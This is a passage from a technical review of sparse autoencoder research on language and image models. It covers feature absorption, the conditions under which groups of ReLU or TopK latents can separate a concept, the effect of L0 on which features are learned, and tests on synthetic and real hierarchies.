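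German, French and Python text produced violations for a similar reason. In German and French, the parents were latents that respond to foreign words within English text, and the children were latents for ordinary English grammar. One of those children fired 2,129 times on English web pages, and its parent was off in 2,115 of those cases. The hierarchies came from the unfamiliar text and didn't exist in the training data. If the theory is right, an autoencoder trained on German should arrange these latents differently, but nobody has reported that experiment.

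The condition is also easier to meet for a pair than for a larger group. The weights in a weighted average sum to one, and if each child fires without the parent on different tokens, every child needs a share of that total. If twenty children each need a weight of a tenth, each passes when paired with the parent, but the group fails because the weights would sum to two. A search over 25 parent latents, each grouped with up to 100 others, found no group that failed on English web pages or Wikipedia, but two of the 25 failed on computer code. In those two groups, the parent fires on nearly every space in an indentation, and each child fires at a different depth within it. The search covered only the parents closest to failing as pairs, so it could have missed other groups that fail.

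The results for the condition on residuals were similar. For each latent, Dorrell calculated the smallest λ that would allow the 50 largest directions in the residual to stay there. On OpenWebText and Wikipedia, including the German and French versions, this λ was at most 35 per cent of the training value. On code, four latents in the main autoencoder needed a λ 1 to 5 per cent above the training value, and a version with 768 latents needed up to 1.9 times the training value.

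To check his estimate of 2.32 for the λ used in training, he measured how far the reconstruction falls short along each latent's direction when that latent fires. The median shortfall was 2.38, close to what the theory requires. But this is weak evidence that the activations are optimal, because training the encoder's offset already pushes the average shortfall towards λ. If the activations were optimal, the shortfall would be λ on every token.

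### Real encoders and other penalties

A single-pass encoder can produce the best activations if all the directions are perpendicular, or if no two have a positive cosine similarity. Even the second, looser condition allows at most twice as many latents as dimensions, and practical dictionaries are often far wider.

Computing activations with an encoder can change which dictionaries are stable. In toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues, autoencoders that used the same direction in the encoder and the dictionary recovered a parent and child separately, given enough latents. That pair would be unstable if activations were unrestricted, because turning off the "dog" latent when the child is present would lower the loss. A tied encoder can't do this without also changing the latent's direction in the dictionary.

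Replacing the encoder after training doesn't make an ordinary autoencoder ideal either. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin Pacela and colleagues (2026) kept the dictionaries that autoencoders had learned but computed the activations with FISTA, which searches for a sparse code separately for each input. The gap in performance remained because the learned directions were substantially wrong. With a good dictionary, the same problem was solvable at every scale they tested. So a trained autoencoder differs from the optimum partly in its directions, which the conditions describe only approximately.

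The argument also relies on the L1 penalty. Like the earlier proof, it doesn't apply to TopK and other rules based on the number of active latents, because partial absorption doesn't reduce that number. Absorption still occurs in such autoencoders, but this proof doesn't explain it. Other theorists have derived conditions under which a hierarchy can be recovered with a fixed number of active latents.

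## Which concepts any combination of latents can pick out, 2025 to 2026

Dorrell's conditions leave out the encoder, which limits the sets of inputs a latent can fire on, whatever the training loss. This raises the question of whether any choice of encoder weights, learned or not, would let one latent, or several firing together, respond to exactly the cases of a given concept.

### The region where a latent fires

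*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder as two steps. The first computes a score for each latent, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. The second replaces the list of scores with the nearest list that obeys a rule. ReLU requires that no entry be negative, and TopK also requires that at most k entries be above zero.

The activation rule determines the shape of the region in which a latent fires. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent fires only if its score is also among the k highest, so its region is only part of a half-space. In the earlier example with directions for Arabic script, DNA sequences and chess notation, the ReLU latent for Arabic fires on every activation within 90 degrees of its direction. Under TopK with k = 1, it fires only in a wedge within 60 degrees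 of its direction, because beyond that another latent scores higher. In higher dimensions these wedges become pyramids, and for larger k a latent's region is a union of them.

A latent can stand for one concept only if the region where it activates matches the concept's cases. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that each type of encoder makes assumptions about the data. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from everything else. TopK encoders assume that concepts differ in angle and, because k is the same for every input, that all concepts need the same number of latents.

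Networks seem to break both assumptions. Some features depend on the size of an activation as well as its direction. If a concept corresponds to medium strength along a direction, no half-space can contain its cases without also including weaker or stronger ones. Features also differ in how many dimensions they need. Truth seems to need one, while the days of the week need two. According to Hindupur and colleagues, ReLU encoders can adapt to differences in dimension but not to curved boundaries, while TopK encoders can handle curved boundaries but not differences in dimension. The limit on dimension applies less to batch TopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents. Two autoencoders with similar sparsity and reconstruction error may therefore reveal different concepts. The paper also introduces SpaDE, an encoder designed to handle both curved boundaries and differences in dimension,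 and reports that it found concepts the other types missed.

### Concepts as sets of inputs

Several latents together may pick out a concept that no single latent fits. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) treats a concept as a set of autoencoder inputs, the activations that its cases produce. A group of latents also defines a set, the inputs on which all of its members fire. The paper defines three standards for how well the two sets must match for an autoencoder to have learned the concept.

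A group of latents detects a concept if it fires on every instance of the concept. This is a weak requirement, since a latent that fires on everything detects every concept. A group separates a concept if it also doesn't fire on any other input in the data. It approximates a concept if the region where it fires matches the concept throughout activation space, including places where the data have no inputs.

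For example, suppose each activation is a single number and the data are five inputs at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A ReLU latent fires either on everything above some value or on everything below it. A latent that fires above 3.5 separates {4} from the other inputs, but it doesn't approximate {4}, because it would also fire on a new input at 100. Adding a second latent that fires below 4.5 gives a much tighter fit, because the two fire together only between 3.5 and 4.5.

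Even separating the input 2 from the other inputs takes two latents, because any latent that fires on 2 also fires on everything to one side of it. If one latent fires above 1.5 and another fires below 2.5, 2 is the only input on which both fire.

No group of latents, however large, can separate {1, 3} from 2. Every latent in the group must fire on both 1 and 3, so its score is positive at both. Its score at 2, the midpoint, is the average of those two scores, so it is also positive and the latent fires on 2 as well.

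The five inputs have 31 non-empty subsets. One latent can separate 9 of them, and two latents can separate 6 more, such as {2} and {1, 2}. The other 16 have a gap in the middle, and no group of latents can separate them.

### The two separability theorems

The general result uses convex hulls, as Dorrell's condition does. Let C be the concept's cases and D all the other inputs. The closure of a set adds any points that the set comes arbitrarily close to. If the weights can take any values, then:

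- one ReLU latent can separate C exactly when hull(C) and the closure of hull(D) have no point in common
- a finite group of ReLU latents can separate C exactly when hull(C) and the closure of D have no point in common

The second condition is weaker because it only requires that the other inputs themselves stay out of the concept's hull, though their averages may fall inside it. In the line example, {2} meets this condition because its hull is the point 2, which lies inside the hull of the other inputs but isn't one of them.

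The argument about midpoints proves one direction of the second theorem. If every latent in a group fires on all of C, each also fires on all of C's hull, including any other inputs there. Conversely, a flat boundary can separate any input outside the hull from the hull, so one latent can exclude that input while still firing on all of C. If the data are bounded and each concept's set includes its own boundary, as the proof assumes, a finite number of such latents excludes everything in D.

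The closure matters when inputs form a continuum. If the data fill the line from 0 to 2 and the concept covers 0 to 1, the other inputs come arbitrarily close to 1. A latent that is positive at 1 is also positive slightly above it, so it can't separate the concept exactly. In practice this makes almost no difference, because a latent that fires exactly when the input is below 1 misses only the point 1.

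Whether latents can pick out a concept depends on where the network places the concept's cases. Suppose the network also stores the square of each number, so that the five inputs become (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16). The midpoint of 1 and 3 is now (2, 5), where there is no input, and two latents can separate {1, 3} because both fire only for 1 and 3. The first fires when y − 4x + 3.5 is positive, which excludes 2, and the second fires when 4x − y − 2 is positive, which excludes 0 and 4. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, so they allow many more such arrangements than a line does. But a concept such as "starts with S" also has thousands of cases, and each case can enlarge the hull.

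Approximating a concept is a stricter requirement than separating it. Zhang and colleagues prove that groups of ReLU latents can approximate a concept to any accuracy only if the concept is convex, apart from a part with negligible probability. For a smoothly rounded convex concept in r dimensions, some group of m latents has an error at most proportional to m^(−2/(r − 1)). Doubling the number of latents cuts this bound to a quarter in two dimensions, but in eleven dimensions it takes 32 times as many latents to halve it.

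### What a TopK latent can do alone

The theorems don't carry over to TopK, because a TopK region need not be convex. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three latents on a line, and a version with five latents shows how much this can matter. In that version, k = 2 and the latents' scores at position x are 1.5, x, 4 − x, 5 − 10x and 10x − 35.

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
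| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | −35 | C, D |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | −5 | −25 | A, C |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | −15 | −15 | B, C |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | −25 | −5 | A, B |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | −35 | 5 | B, E |

Latent A fires on exactly 1 and 3, the set that no group of ReLU latents can separate. Its own score never changes, so whether it fires depends only on the scores of four competing latents. Someone who looked only at latent A's inputs might take it for a simple detector.

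Competition among latents removes inputs from the region that a group of ReLU latents with the same scores would pick out. This can also do harm, because the removed inputs may be genuine cases of the concept rather than false alarms.

### Why a wider dictionary may not separate two concepts

A wider dictionary can split a polysemantic latent into one latent for each of its concepts, as researchers usually hope, if it gains a boundary that passes between the concepts. But if one concept is {1, 3} and an unrelated one is {2}, splitting could still produce one group for 1 and another for 3, with no group that covers the whole first concept without the second.

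A rule that accepts any input on which either group fires could recover {1, 3}. The theorems don't cover such either-or rules, or classifiers that add up several latents' activations, like those Chanin and colleagues used to find a letter's main latents. With a finite set of distinct inputs, an either-or rule can pick out any concept, because a separate group can isolate each input. If every input has its own group, the dictionary is only a list of examples. Restricting the theorems to latents that fire together therefore keeps the question meaningful, but a concept that is impossible to pick out under that restriction may still be recoverable from the latents' activity by other rules.

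A hierarchy does not prevent separation. A group of latents can separate a child concept from the rest of its parent if the parent's other cases all stay at least some minimum distance from the child's hull. For example, if "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular features of strength 1, a poodle is at (1, 0), a labrador at (1, 1) and everything else at (0, 0). A latent that fires when the first entry exceeds 0.5 separates dogs, and one that does the same with the second entry separates labradors. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives a latent for dogs other than labradors, as in full absorption. A ReLU encoder can therefore implement either the dictionary with a latent for all dogs or the one with absorption, and the sparsity penalty favours the one with absorption.

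Latents could not separate labradors from poodles if the network placed some labradors at (1, 1) and others at (1, −1), because poodles would then lie exactly between them. Any group of latents that fired on all labradors would also fire on poodles, although a single latent could still pick out dogs in general.

### How many concepts the groups could name

Combining latents greatly increases the number of concepts that a dictionary could represent. If each concept has its own set of at most q latents, a dictionary of N latents can represent at most

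N + (number of pairs) + … + (number of sets of size q)

A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents can pick out at most 16,384 concepts if each concept must have its own latent. The limit rises to about 134 million if pairs of latents can also pick out concepts, and to about 733 billion if sets of three can too. A billion concepts would need a billion latents if each had its own, but only about 45,000 if each could use a pair.

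This bound counts possible labels, many of which are useless. If a "labrador" latent fires only when the "dog" latent does, the pair picks out the same inputs as "labrador" alone. Latents for different breeds may never fire together, so their pair picks out nothing. Under TopK, no more than k latents can fire together, so larger sets also pick out nothing.

### Reading one feature when many are present

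The number of features present at once sets another limit. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, ask when a weighted sum and a threshold can detect one feature in an activation that is the sum of all the features present. This is the one-latent question with "feature i is present" as the concept. In their basic setting, any combination of up to s features can be present, each at strength 1.

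The answer depends on how well the other features can imitate feature i. Write its direction as a weighted sum of the others' directions, with every weight between −1 and 1. Let P be the sum of the positive weights and N the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. The limit for the feature is

κ = the smallest possible value of max(P, 1 + N)

A weighted sum and a threshold can detect feature i whenever s is below κ, but they fail on some combinations once s reaches κ. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation leaves feature i and some of the others on one side, and only other features on the opposite side. Both sides produce the same activation, so no threshold on a weighted sum can separate them. If no such equation exists, κ is infinite.

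For the three directions at 120 degrees, the Arabic direction is the negative of the sum of the DNA and chess directions. P is 0 and N is 2, so κ is 3. A threshold can detect Arabic when at most two features are present, but when all three are present the directions cancel, so it can't.

The weights needn't be whole numbers. Suppose a network has perpendicular features for "blue" and "triangle" and a third feature whose direction is (blue + triangle)/√2. The third direction is then the sum of 0.71 times each of the others, and κ is 1.41. If up to two features can be present at once, no latent or group of latents can detect the third feature, because the activation for blue and triangle together, (1, 1), lies in the convex hull of the activations that contain it.

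The number of dimensions d also limits how many features can be present at once and still be detected by a threshold. If there are more than d + 1 features in total, no arrangement of directions lets a threshold detect every feature when more than about d/2 are present. For activations with 512 dimensions, that limit is about 256 features.

Borobia and colleagues applied a related test to 40 sets of directions: 24 released autoencoder dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from another language model. In every set, at least one feature was certain to become undetectable once enough features could be present at once. That threshold ranged from 13 to 45 features, which was 4 to 40 fewer than for random directions of the same number and dimension. The average interference under the best linear readout was also higher than for random directions in every set. A comparison of one pair of models suggests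 that the extra interference comes from what a model has learned, because autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy came much closer to the theoretical minimum than those trained on the learned model in all ten layers tested.

These are worst-case limits, so a feature fails if the threshold gives the wrong result for even one combination, including one that never occurs in text. A strict hierarchy rules out some combinations, since a labrador is always a dog, and removing combinations cannot make detection harder. The test on released dictionaries also assumes that each latent's direction is a feature of the network, which splitting and absorption give reason to doubt.

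### What trained latents achieve

The separability theorems describe what some encoder could do, but training only optimizes for sparse codes that reconstruct the input well. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how closely groups of trained latents match known concepts, choosing the latents by their F1 scores. They used artificial clusters, photographs of ten kinds of object, and sentences from Yelp reviews labelled with the review's star rating. The scores in the table come from selected autoencoders, and those for artificial data come from the best of ten training runs.

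| Concept | Encoder | F1 with one latent | F1 with a group | Latents in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster surrounded by others | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Cluster surrounded by others | TopK | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| Cluster at the edge | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 | 3 |
| Photographs of tench, a fish | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| Sentences from one-star reviews | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

The surrounded cluster behaves like the input 2 on the line. Each ReLU latent that covers it also covers clusters on one side, and the seven latents exclude different neighbours. Some of them may look polysemantic on their own, although each supplies a boundary needed to isolate the cluster.

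One boundary is enough to separate the cluster at the edge, and other autoencoders in the study did so with a single latent. This autoencoder needed three latents because it hadn't learned the right boundary. A concept that takes several latents may therefore be hard to separate, or the dictionary may be a poor fit for it.

In a test with overlapping clusters, boundaries constructed by hand had an error of 0.0142, compared with 0.0235 for the best trained ReLU latents, so better boundaries were possible than the ones training found. On the photographs, a linear classifier trained on the labels reached an F1 of 0.998 for the concepts, while the best groups of latents reached 0.897 with TopK and 0.752 with ReLU. The comparison is uneven because the classifier had more supervision and was scored on its own training data, but it still suggests that the activations held enough information to close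 most of the gap.

For 12 of the 15 real concepts, a single TopK latent had the best score of any latent or group of latents from either type of encoder. This is consistent with the earlier point that one TopK latent can use the boundaries that competing latents create.

Groups of latents can also detect concepts missing from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues left all photographs of tench out of the training data, the best TopK group still detected them with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single latent when the photographs were included. A high score for a group is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the concept.

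All of these scores depend only on when latents fire, not on their decoder directions. A group of latents can pick out a concept exactly while its decoder directions add something else to the reconstruction. For example, removing a group that separates "dog" from other inputs may not remove the dog direction from the activation.

### Arranging latents in a lattice

Zhang and colleagues compare whole hierarchies using formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that arranges sets by inclusion. Each node in the arrangement pairs a set of latents with the inputs on which all of them fire. For example, one latent on the line might fire on {2, 3, 4} and another on {0, 1, 2}. Both of these input sets belong to nodes, and so does {2}, where both latents fire. The set {1, 2} doesn't, because the only latent that fires on all of it also fires on 0.

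The node {2} sits below two broader nodes, so the arrangement is a lattice rather than a tree. A lattice can place "blue triangle" under both "blue" and "triangle", which tree-structured autoencoders can't do.

The region for one concept can contain the region for another even when the second isn't a special case of the first. For example, a latent that fires above 2.5 covers both 3 and 4, so an observer might take 4 for a special case of 3. The same thing happened in artificial data without any hierarchy, where groups of latents chosen for inner clusters covered 92 to 95 per cent of the neighbouring clusters further out, while groups chosen for the outer clusters covered 70 to 73 per cent of the inner ones. An apparent hierarchy can therefore come partly from the shape of half-spaces.

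### Human hierarchies in Gemma-2-2B

The largest test ran 36 public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on 168,964 tokens from the first-letter task. The autoencoders had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents each and used either ReLU or TopK encoders. Zhang and colleagues defined 1,628 concepts, mostly letters, prefixes and other spelling patterns, plus a few word lists such as weekdays. They assigned each concept its most specific latent, the one that fires on the fewest tokens while covering at least 70 per cent of the concept's cases. They counted one latent's region as inside another's if the second latent also fired on at least 70 per cent of the first's tokens.

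This gave 58,104 pairs of parent and child concepts, counting each pair once per autoencoder. Only 0.8 per cent had a child latent strictly inside the parent latent.

| Outcome | All pairs | Two-letter prefix within letter | Word list within wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's latent strictly inside parent's | 0.8% | 0.3% | 12.4% |
| Same latent for both | 39.4% | 38.2% | 20.7% |
| Neither latent inside the other | 29.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% |
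| No suitable latent for the parent | 30.1% | 34.3% | 6.6% |
| Parent's latent inside child's | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The headline share of nested pairs is low most often because the child concept has no latent of its own. Where the parent has a suitable latent, between 78 and 98 per cent of child concepts still fall inside its region, depending on the kind of concept. About two-thirds of the pairs are a three-letter prefix within a two-letter one, such as "str" within "st", and the model may have no feature for many of these. Word lists are closer to the hierarchies that people care about, and their share of nested pairs is 15 times as high, though that figure comes from only eleven pairs per autoencoder.

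The pairs in which neither latent contains the other are more informative. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each prefix with a random subset of its letter's tokens of the same size, the share of such pairs fell from 27 to 1.4 per cent, so the result depends on what the latents respond to. In one TopK autoencoder, the most specific latent for "tw" was the W latent, not the T latent. Latents for letters often respond to a letter near the start of a token, so "tw" fits both latents, and the W latent is more specific because it fires on fewer tokens. Across all the autoencoders, only 5 per cent of letters had a latent that matched the letter closely.

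Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison starting from the latents instead of human concepts. For each latent, they looked for the smallest other latent whose region contained its own. When this broader latent fired on under 1 per cent of tokens, 70 per cent of the 40 pairs tested formed a real hierarchy, such as latents for Reuters and CNN under one for news media. But 87 per cent of the narrower latents had only a parent that fired on over 10 per cent of tokens, and just 3 per cent of those pairs formed a real hierarchy. These broad latents resemble the false parents in *Tree SAE*.

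Pairs of latents sometimes expressed a concept that neither expressed alone, as the theorem on groups allows. Among 120 pairs that fired together much more often than chance, a language model's short description fitted the shared tokens well in only 31 per cent. In one pair, a latent for forms of "add" and one for verbs of sorting fired together on words for adding, inserting and deleting. The evidence covers only single tokens, so it is of little use for judging concepts that depend on longer passages.

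### Absorption as overlap

Chanin and colleagues described absorption as a child latent taking over part of its parent's role. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the latents that absorb first letters often aren't children of the letter. One TopK autoencoder with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40 has a latent for S that misses 682 test tokens beginning with that letter. A single other latent, which responds to the letters "st", absorbs 306 of them. Only 56 per cent of this latent's tokens begin with S, and the rest include "estanding" and "RestController". The concepts "S near the start" and "st anywhere" overlap on tokens such as "stasis", but neither contains the other.

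Of the 7,067 absorbing latents in the study, none had a region inside its parent latent's region. This alone is weak evidence against a strict hierarchy, because a "labrador" latent that had fully absorbed the dog direction would also fire only where the "dog" latent did not, even though every labrador is a dog. Stronger evidence is that about half of the absorbing latents' tokens did not begin with the letter in question. Many of these latents respond to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Absorption of this kind resembles the composition of independent features, where the "blue" latent does not fire on blue triangles because a "blue triangle" latent fires instead. A theory that applies only to strict hierarchies would therefore miss many real cases.

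The TopK autoencoders also show how the gap arises without an L1 penalty. When k was 20 and an absorbing or other narrow latent fired in place of the letter's main latents, the main latent's score was still positive on 85 to 96 per cent of the tokens. The encoder had detected the letter, but other latents scored higher. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, the parent latent's encoder has to subtract the child's direction. Raising k slightly wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because at k of 80 or more the main latent typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th.

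The pattern also changes with L0. The next table compares three separately trained TopK autoencoders, each with about 65,000 latents, using results averaged over the 26 letters. A latent counts as narrow if at least half of its tokens belong to the letter.

| L0 | Main latent fires when a narrow one does | Letter's tokens on which only a narrow latent fires | Precision of main latent | Letters it covers at least half of |
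|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 35% | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 91% | 4% | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 99% | 0% | 0.16 | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 40, the main latent is fairly specific but has large gaps. At 160, it usually fires together with the narrower latents, as a parent should, but over half of its firings are on other letters. At 640, the gaps are gone because the latent fires so broadly that it covers at least half of each of about nine letters. An autoencoder can therefore appear to absorb its parents, follow the hierarchy or be polysemantic, depending on the L0 it was trained at.

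## Tests on data whose hierarchy is known, 2025 to 2026

Nobody can say which of those L0 values suits Gemma-2-2B, because the number of features active on each of its tokens is unknown. Without a list of the model's features, we also can't tell whether the latents from a split are subcategories that the model represents or fragments that the sparsity penalty produced.

Artificial data avoid this problem because researchers choose the features. Most earlier toy experiments had a few dozen features or fewer, while a benchmark from 2026 has 16,384. A failure on such data is more informative than a success, because the data have exactly the structure that the method assumes, and a real network may not.

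### Too few or too many active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features present. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between a shorter description and a more accurate one.

The smallest example has five perpendicular features, each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so two are present on average. One of them tends to occur with each of the other four. A batch TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. A second autoencoder started from the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away. The latents for the four features each took on part of the fifth feature's direction. When the fifth feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the latents took on a negative component of its direction. Uncorrelated features did not mix. By the same process, a language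 model's latent for French poetry might include a negative component of the direction for Harry Potter.

A larger example has 50 features, of which 11 are present on average. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many stayed correct, while with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features.

Training to minimize reconstruction error causes the mixing at low L0. With five active latents, the trained autoencoder had an average error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Most papers on new designs compare reconstruction at equal sparsity, and that comparison would lead a reader to reject the correct dictionary here.

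Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove this for two perpendicular features and one active latent. Suppose 20 per cent of inputs are blue but not triangles, 10 per cent are blue triangles, and both features have strength 1. A pure "blue" latent leaves an error of 1 on each blue triangle, or 0.1 on average over all inputs. Tilting the latent 22.5 degrees towards "triangle" lowers the average to 0.059. Some tilt reduces the error if the two features ever occur together, even if they are independent. The proof therefore works without the correlation that mattered in the five-feature runs, but its limit of one active latent is much stricter than 1.8 latents for two features.

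Correcting L0 late in training doesn't always help. In the 50-feature example, an autoencoder that started with an L0 of 20 and ended at 11 learned the right features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average similarity between pairs of latents as a rough guide to the correct L0. It should be lowest near the correct L0, because latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In the 50-feature example, it was lowest at an L0 of 11. In autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built from a few latents also did best at roughly that L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most of those in common use are too sparse.

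In the first-letter task on the same model, single latents matched letters best at a lower L0, between 25 and 100. The type of test may explain the difference, since each classifier in one of the newer comparisons could combine 16 latents, which makes the imprecision of any one latent less important. There may also be no single correct L0. At 750, some Gemma latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. The best L0 depends on the autoencoder's width too. One with only 25 latents for the 50 features did best at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present, though feature hedging still left some mixing. On one layer of Gemma, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0, so it is more useful for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one.

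### Five designs on 16,384 features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combine hierarchy, correlation and superposition in one large artificial dataset. Its 16,384 feature directions share 768 dimensions. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, which they estimate is as much overlap as a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

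To build an activation, the generator draws a random number for every feature and marks the feature as present if the number exceeds a threshold. Common features have low thresholds, and frequencies range from 0.05 to 40 per cent. The random numbers depend partly on 25 shared factors, so some features tend to occur together. The generator then applies the hierarchy, which contains 10,880 features in 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. It removes every child whose parent is absent, keeps at most one child of each parent, and makes a child stronger when its parent is stronger. About 34 features remain on a typical input.

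Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, JumpReLU, batch TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit autoencoders at L0 values from 15 to 45. Each had 4,096 latents, enough to match at most a quarter of the features. The paper's two main scores are averages over latents, and neither measures how many features were recovered. The first pairs latents with true features and averages the cosine similarities of their directions. The second averages each latent's F1 score as a detector for the feature closest to it.

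Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both measures of recovery, with average F1 peaking at about 0.88, but their reconstruction was poor. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both measures. Batch TopK and JumpReLU performed similarly, falling between these extremes. No design recovered its features perfectly at any L0. Classifiers trained with labels reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations did contain the information. As with first letters, a higher L0 reduced missed cases but increased false alarms.

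Matching pursuit's result likely comes from its step-by-step search, which apparently uses chance overlaps between directions to fit an activation with the wrong latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forces features to overlap more, the other designs reconstructed activations less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed them better, even though its latents matched the true features less well. The same behavior may explain why it had the best reconstruction but poor absorption scores on GPT-2 in *Tree SAE*.

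Matryoshka still had the highest scores on both recovery measures in most variations, including one with trees six levels deep. But when each feature's strength varied greatly from input to input, the plain L1 autoencoder found the most accurate directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can't explain this result.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the fault lies with the autoencoders and their training, since every feature in the data is a direction by construction. The benchmark doesn't show how much of the fault is due to hierarchy, because the data has four times as many features as the autoencoders have latents, and hedging then lowers the reconstruction error even among features outside any hierarchy. They consider this a fair test because autoencoders for language models also have fewer latents than there are features to recover.

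### Near-perfect reconstruction without the features

Many latents in that benchmark at least detected a true feature well. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found conditions under which flat autoencoders learn almost no clean latents.

The experiment follows a protocol from a research agenda by Lionel Levine. The data have 256 features, arranged in 128 pairs, in 64 dimensions. Each feature is present on one input in 32, except that in a nested pair the child can occur only with its parent. The protocol varies the share of nested pairs from none to all, the L1 penalty across five values, and the width among 128, 256 and 512 latents, for 165 combinations. A run counts as recovering the features if each has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. It counts as merging features if some latent is close to a positive mixture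 of two of them, as the child latent is in full absorption.

Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders under the exact protocol, covering ten combinations, and another 3,300 with a faster training procedure, covering all 165 combinations. None recovered all the features or merged a pair, although the 1,100 with only 128 latents had too few to recover them all. In the first 200 runs, 215 of 51,200 features had a latent of their own.

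Reconstruction was nevertheless almost perfect, because the autoencoders used far too many latents. With half the pairs nested, an input contains about six features, but the 256-latent autoencoders whose directions came closest to the true features used about 115 latents per input. In those runs, the typical feature had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with its nearest latent. Random directions would reach about 0.34, so training had brought the latents closer to the features, but they were still well short of matching them. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. About 31 per cent of latents were active at the weakest penalty and 48 per cent at the strongest, so a stronger penalty made the activations smaller but didn't make the code sparse.

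Hierarchy doesn't seem to have prevented recovery. In the larger set of runs, the best combination recovered 4.6 per cent of the features when no pairs were nested and 4.5 per cent when all were. Width mattered more. In the one comparison under the exact protocol, doubling the width from 256 to 512 raised the share recovered from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, and some features then had two latents. Training for twice as long changed almost nothing in the setting where Plascencia tried it.

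Plascencia doesn't claim that recovery is impossible. Theory suggests that sparse coding can in principle recover features in superposition, and these runs tested only one simple design on one random set of directions. The data are also crowded, with eight features present in 64 dimensions without nesting, nearly three times as many per dimension as in *SynthSAEBench*. The experiment can't isolate the effect of hierarchy, because nesting a pair also makes the child 32 times rarer.

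The result limits what theorems about ideal dictionaries can predict. Levine's agenda includes a proof that the best dictionary for one parent and one child merges them, which agrees with Dorrell's analysis. Yet no autoencoder trained here merged the two. The cause could be the single-pass encoder, the much larger number of features, the finite data or the path training took.

### Parents and children in image models

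For real networks, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, replace the missing list of features with requirements that a hierarchy of latents should meet. Each latent should stand for a recognisable concept. A child should be more specific than its parent, and the children of one parent should resemble one another. Four further requirements concern individual inputs:

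- When a child fires, its parent fires too.
- The parent usually fires at least as strongly as the child.
- An active parent often has an active child.
- The strengths of parent and child rise and fall together.

In what Grandien and colleagues call hard absorption, the parent stays at zero while its child fires, which breaks the first of these four. In soft absorption, both fire, but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. Chanin and colleagues saw a similar partial effect in their toy runs, and the first-letter absorption rate largely misses it.

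None of the measures needs labels. Grandien and colleagues tested the specificity and similarity measures on the known class hierarchy of ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs. In 94 per cent of parent–child pairs, the child scored as more specific than the parent.

Grandien and colleagues then compared six designs on activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and from image patches in Gemma-4 E2B. Of the two Matryoshka versions, one nests dictionaries of different widths, as Bussmann and colleagues did, and the other nests different numbers of active latents. EWG-SAE gives separate groups of latents different sparsity penalties. The gated design of Muchane and colleagues has built-in parents. In the other designs, Grandien and colleagues linked two latents if one was active for at least 90 per cent of the other's total activation, then removed links that looked like noise.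 The table shows the results for CLIP, with about 6,140 latents per autoencoder.

| Design | Latents in hierarchy | Parents | Latents at third level or below | Variance not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 | 11.0% |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 99 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested activity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
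| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.1% |
| Gated | 6,137 | 361 | 0 | 11.5% |

Matching pursuit again had the best reconstruction. It produced no hierarchy here, probably because removing one latent's contribution makes a similar latent unlikely to fire next.

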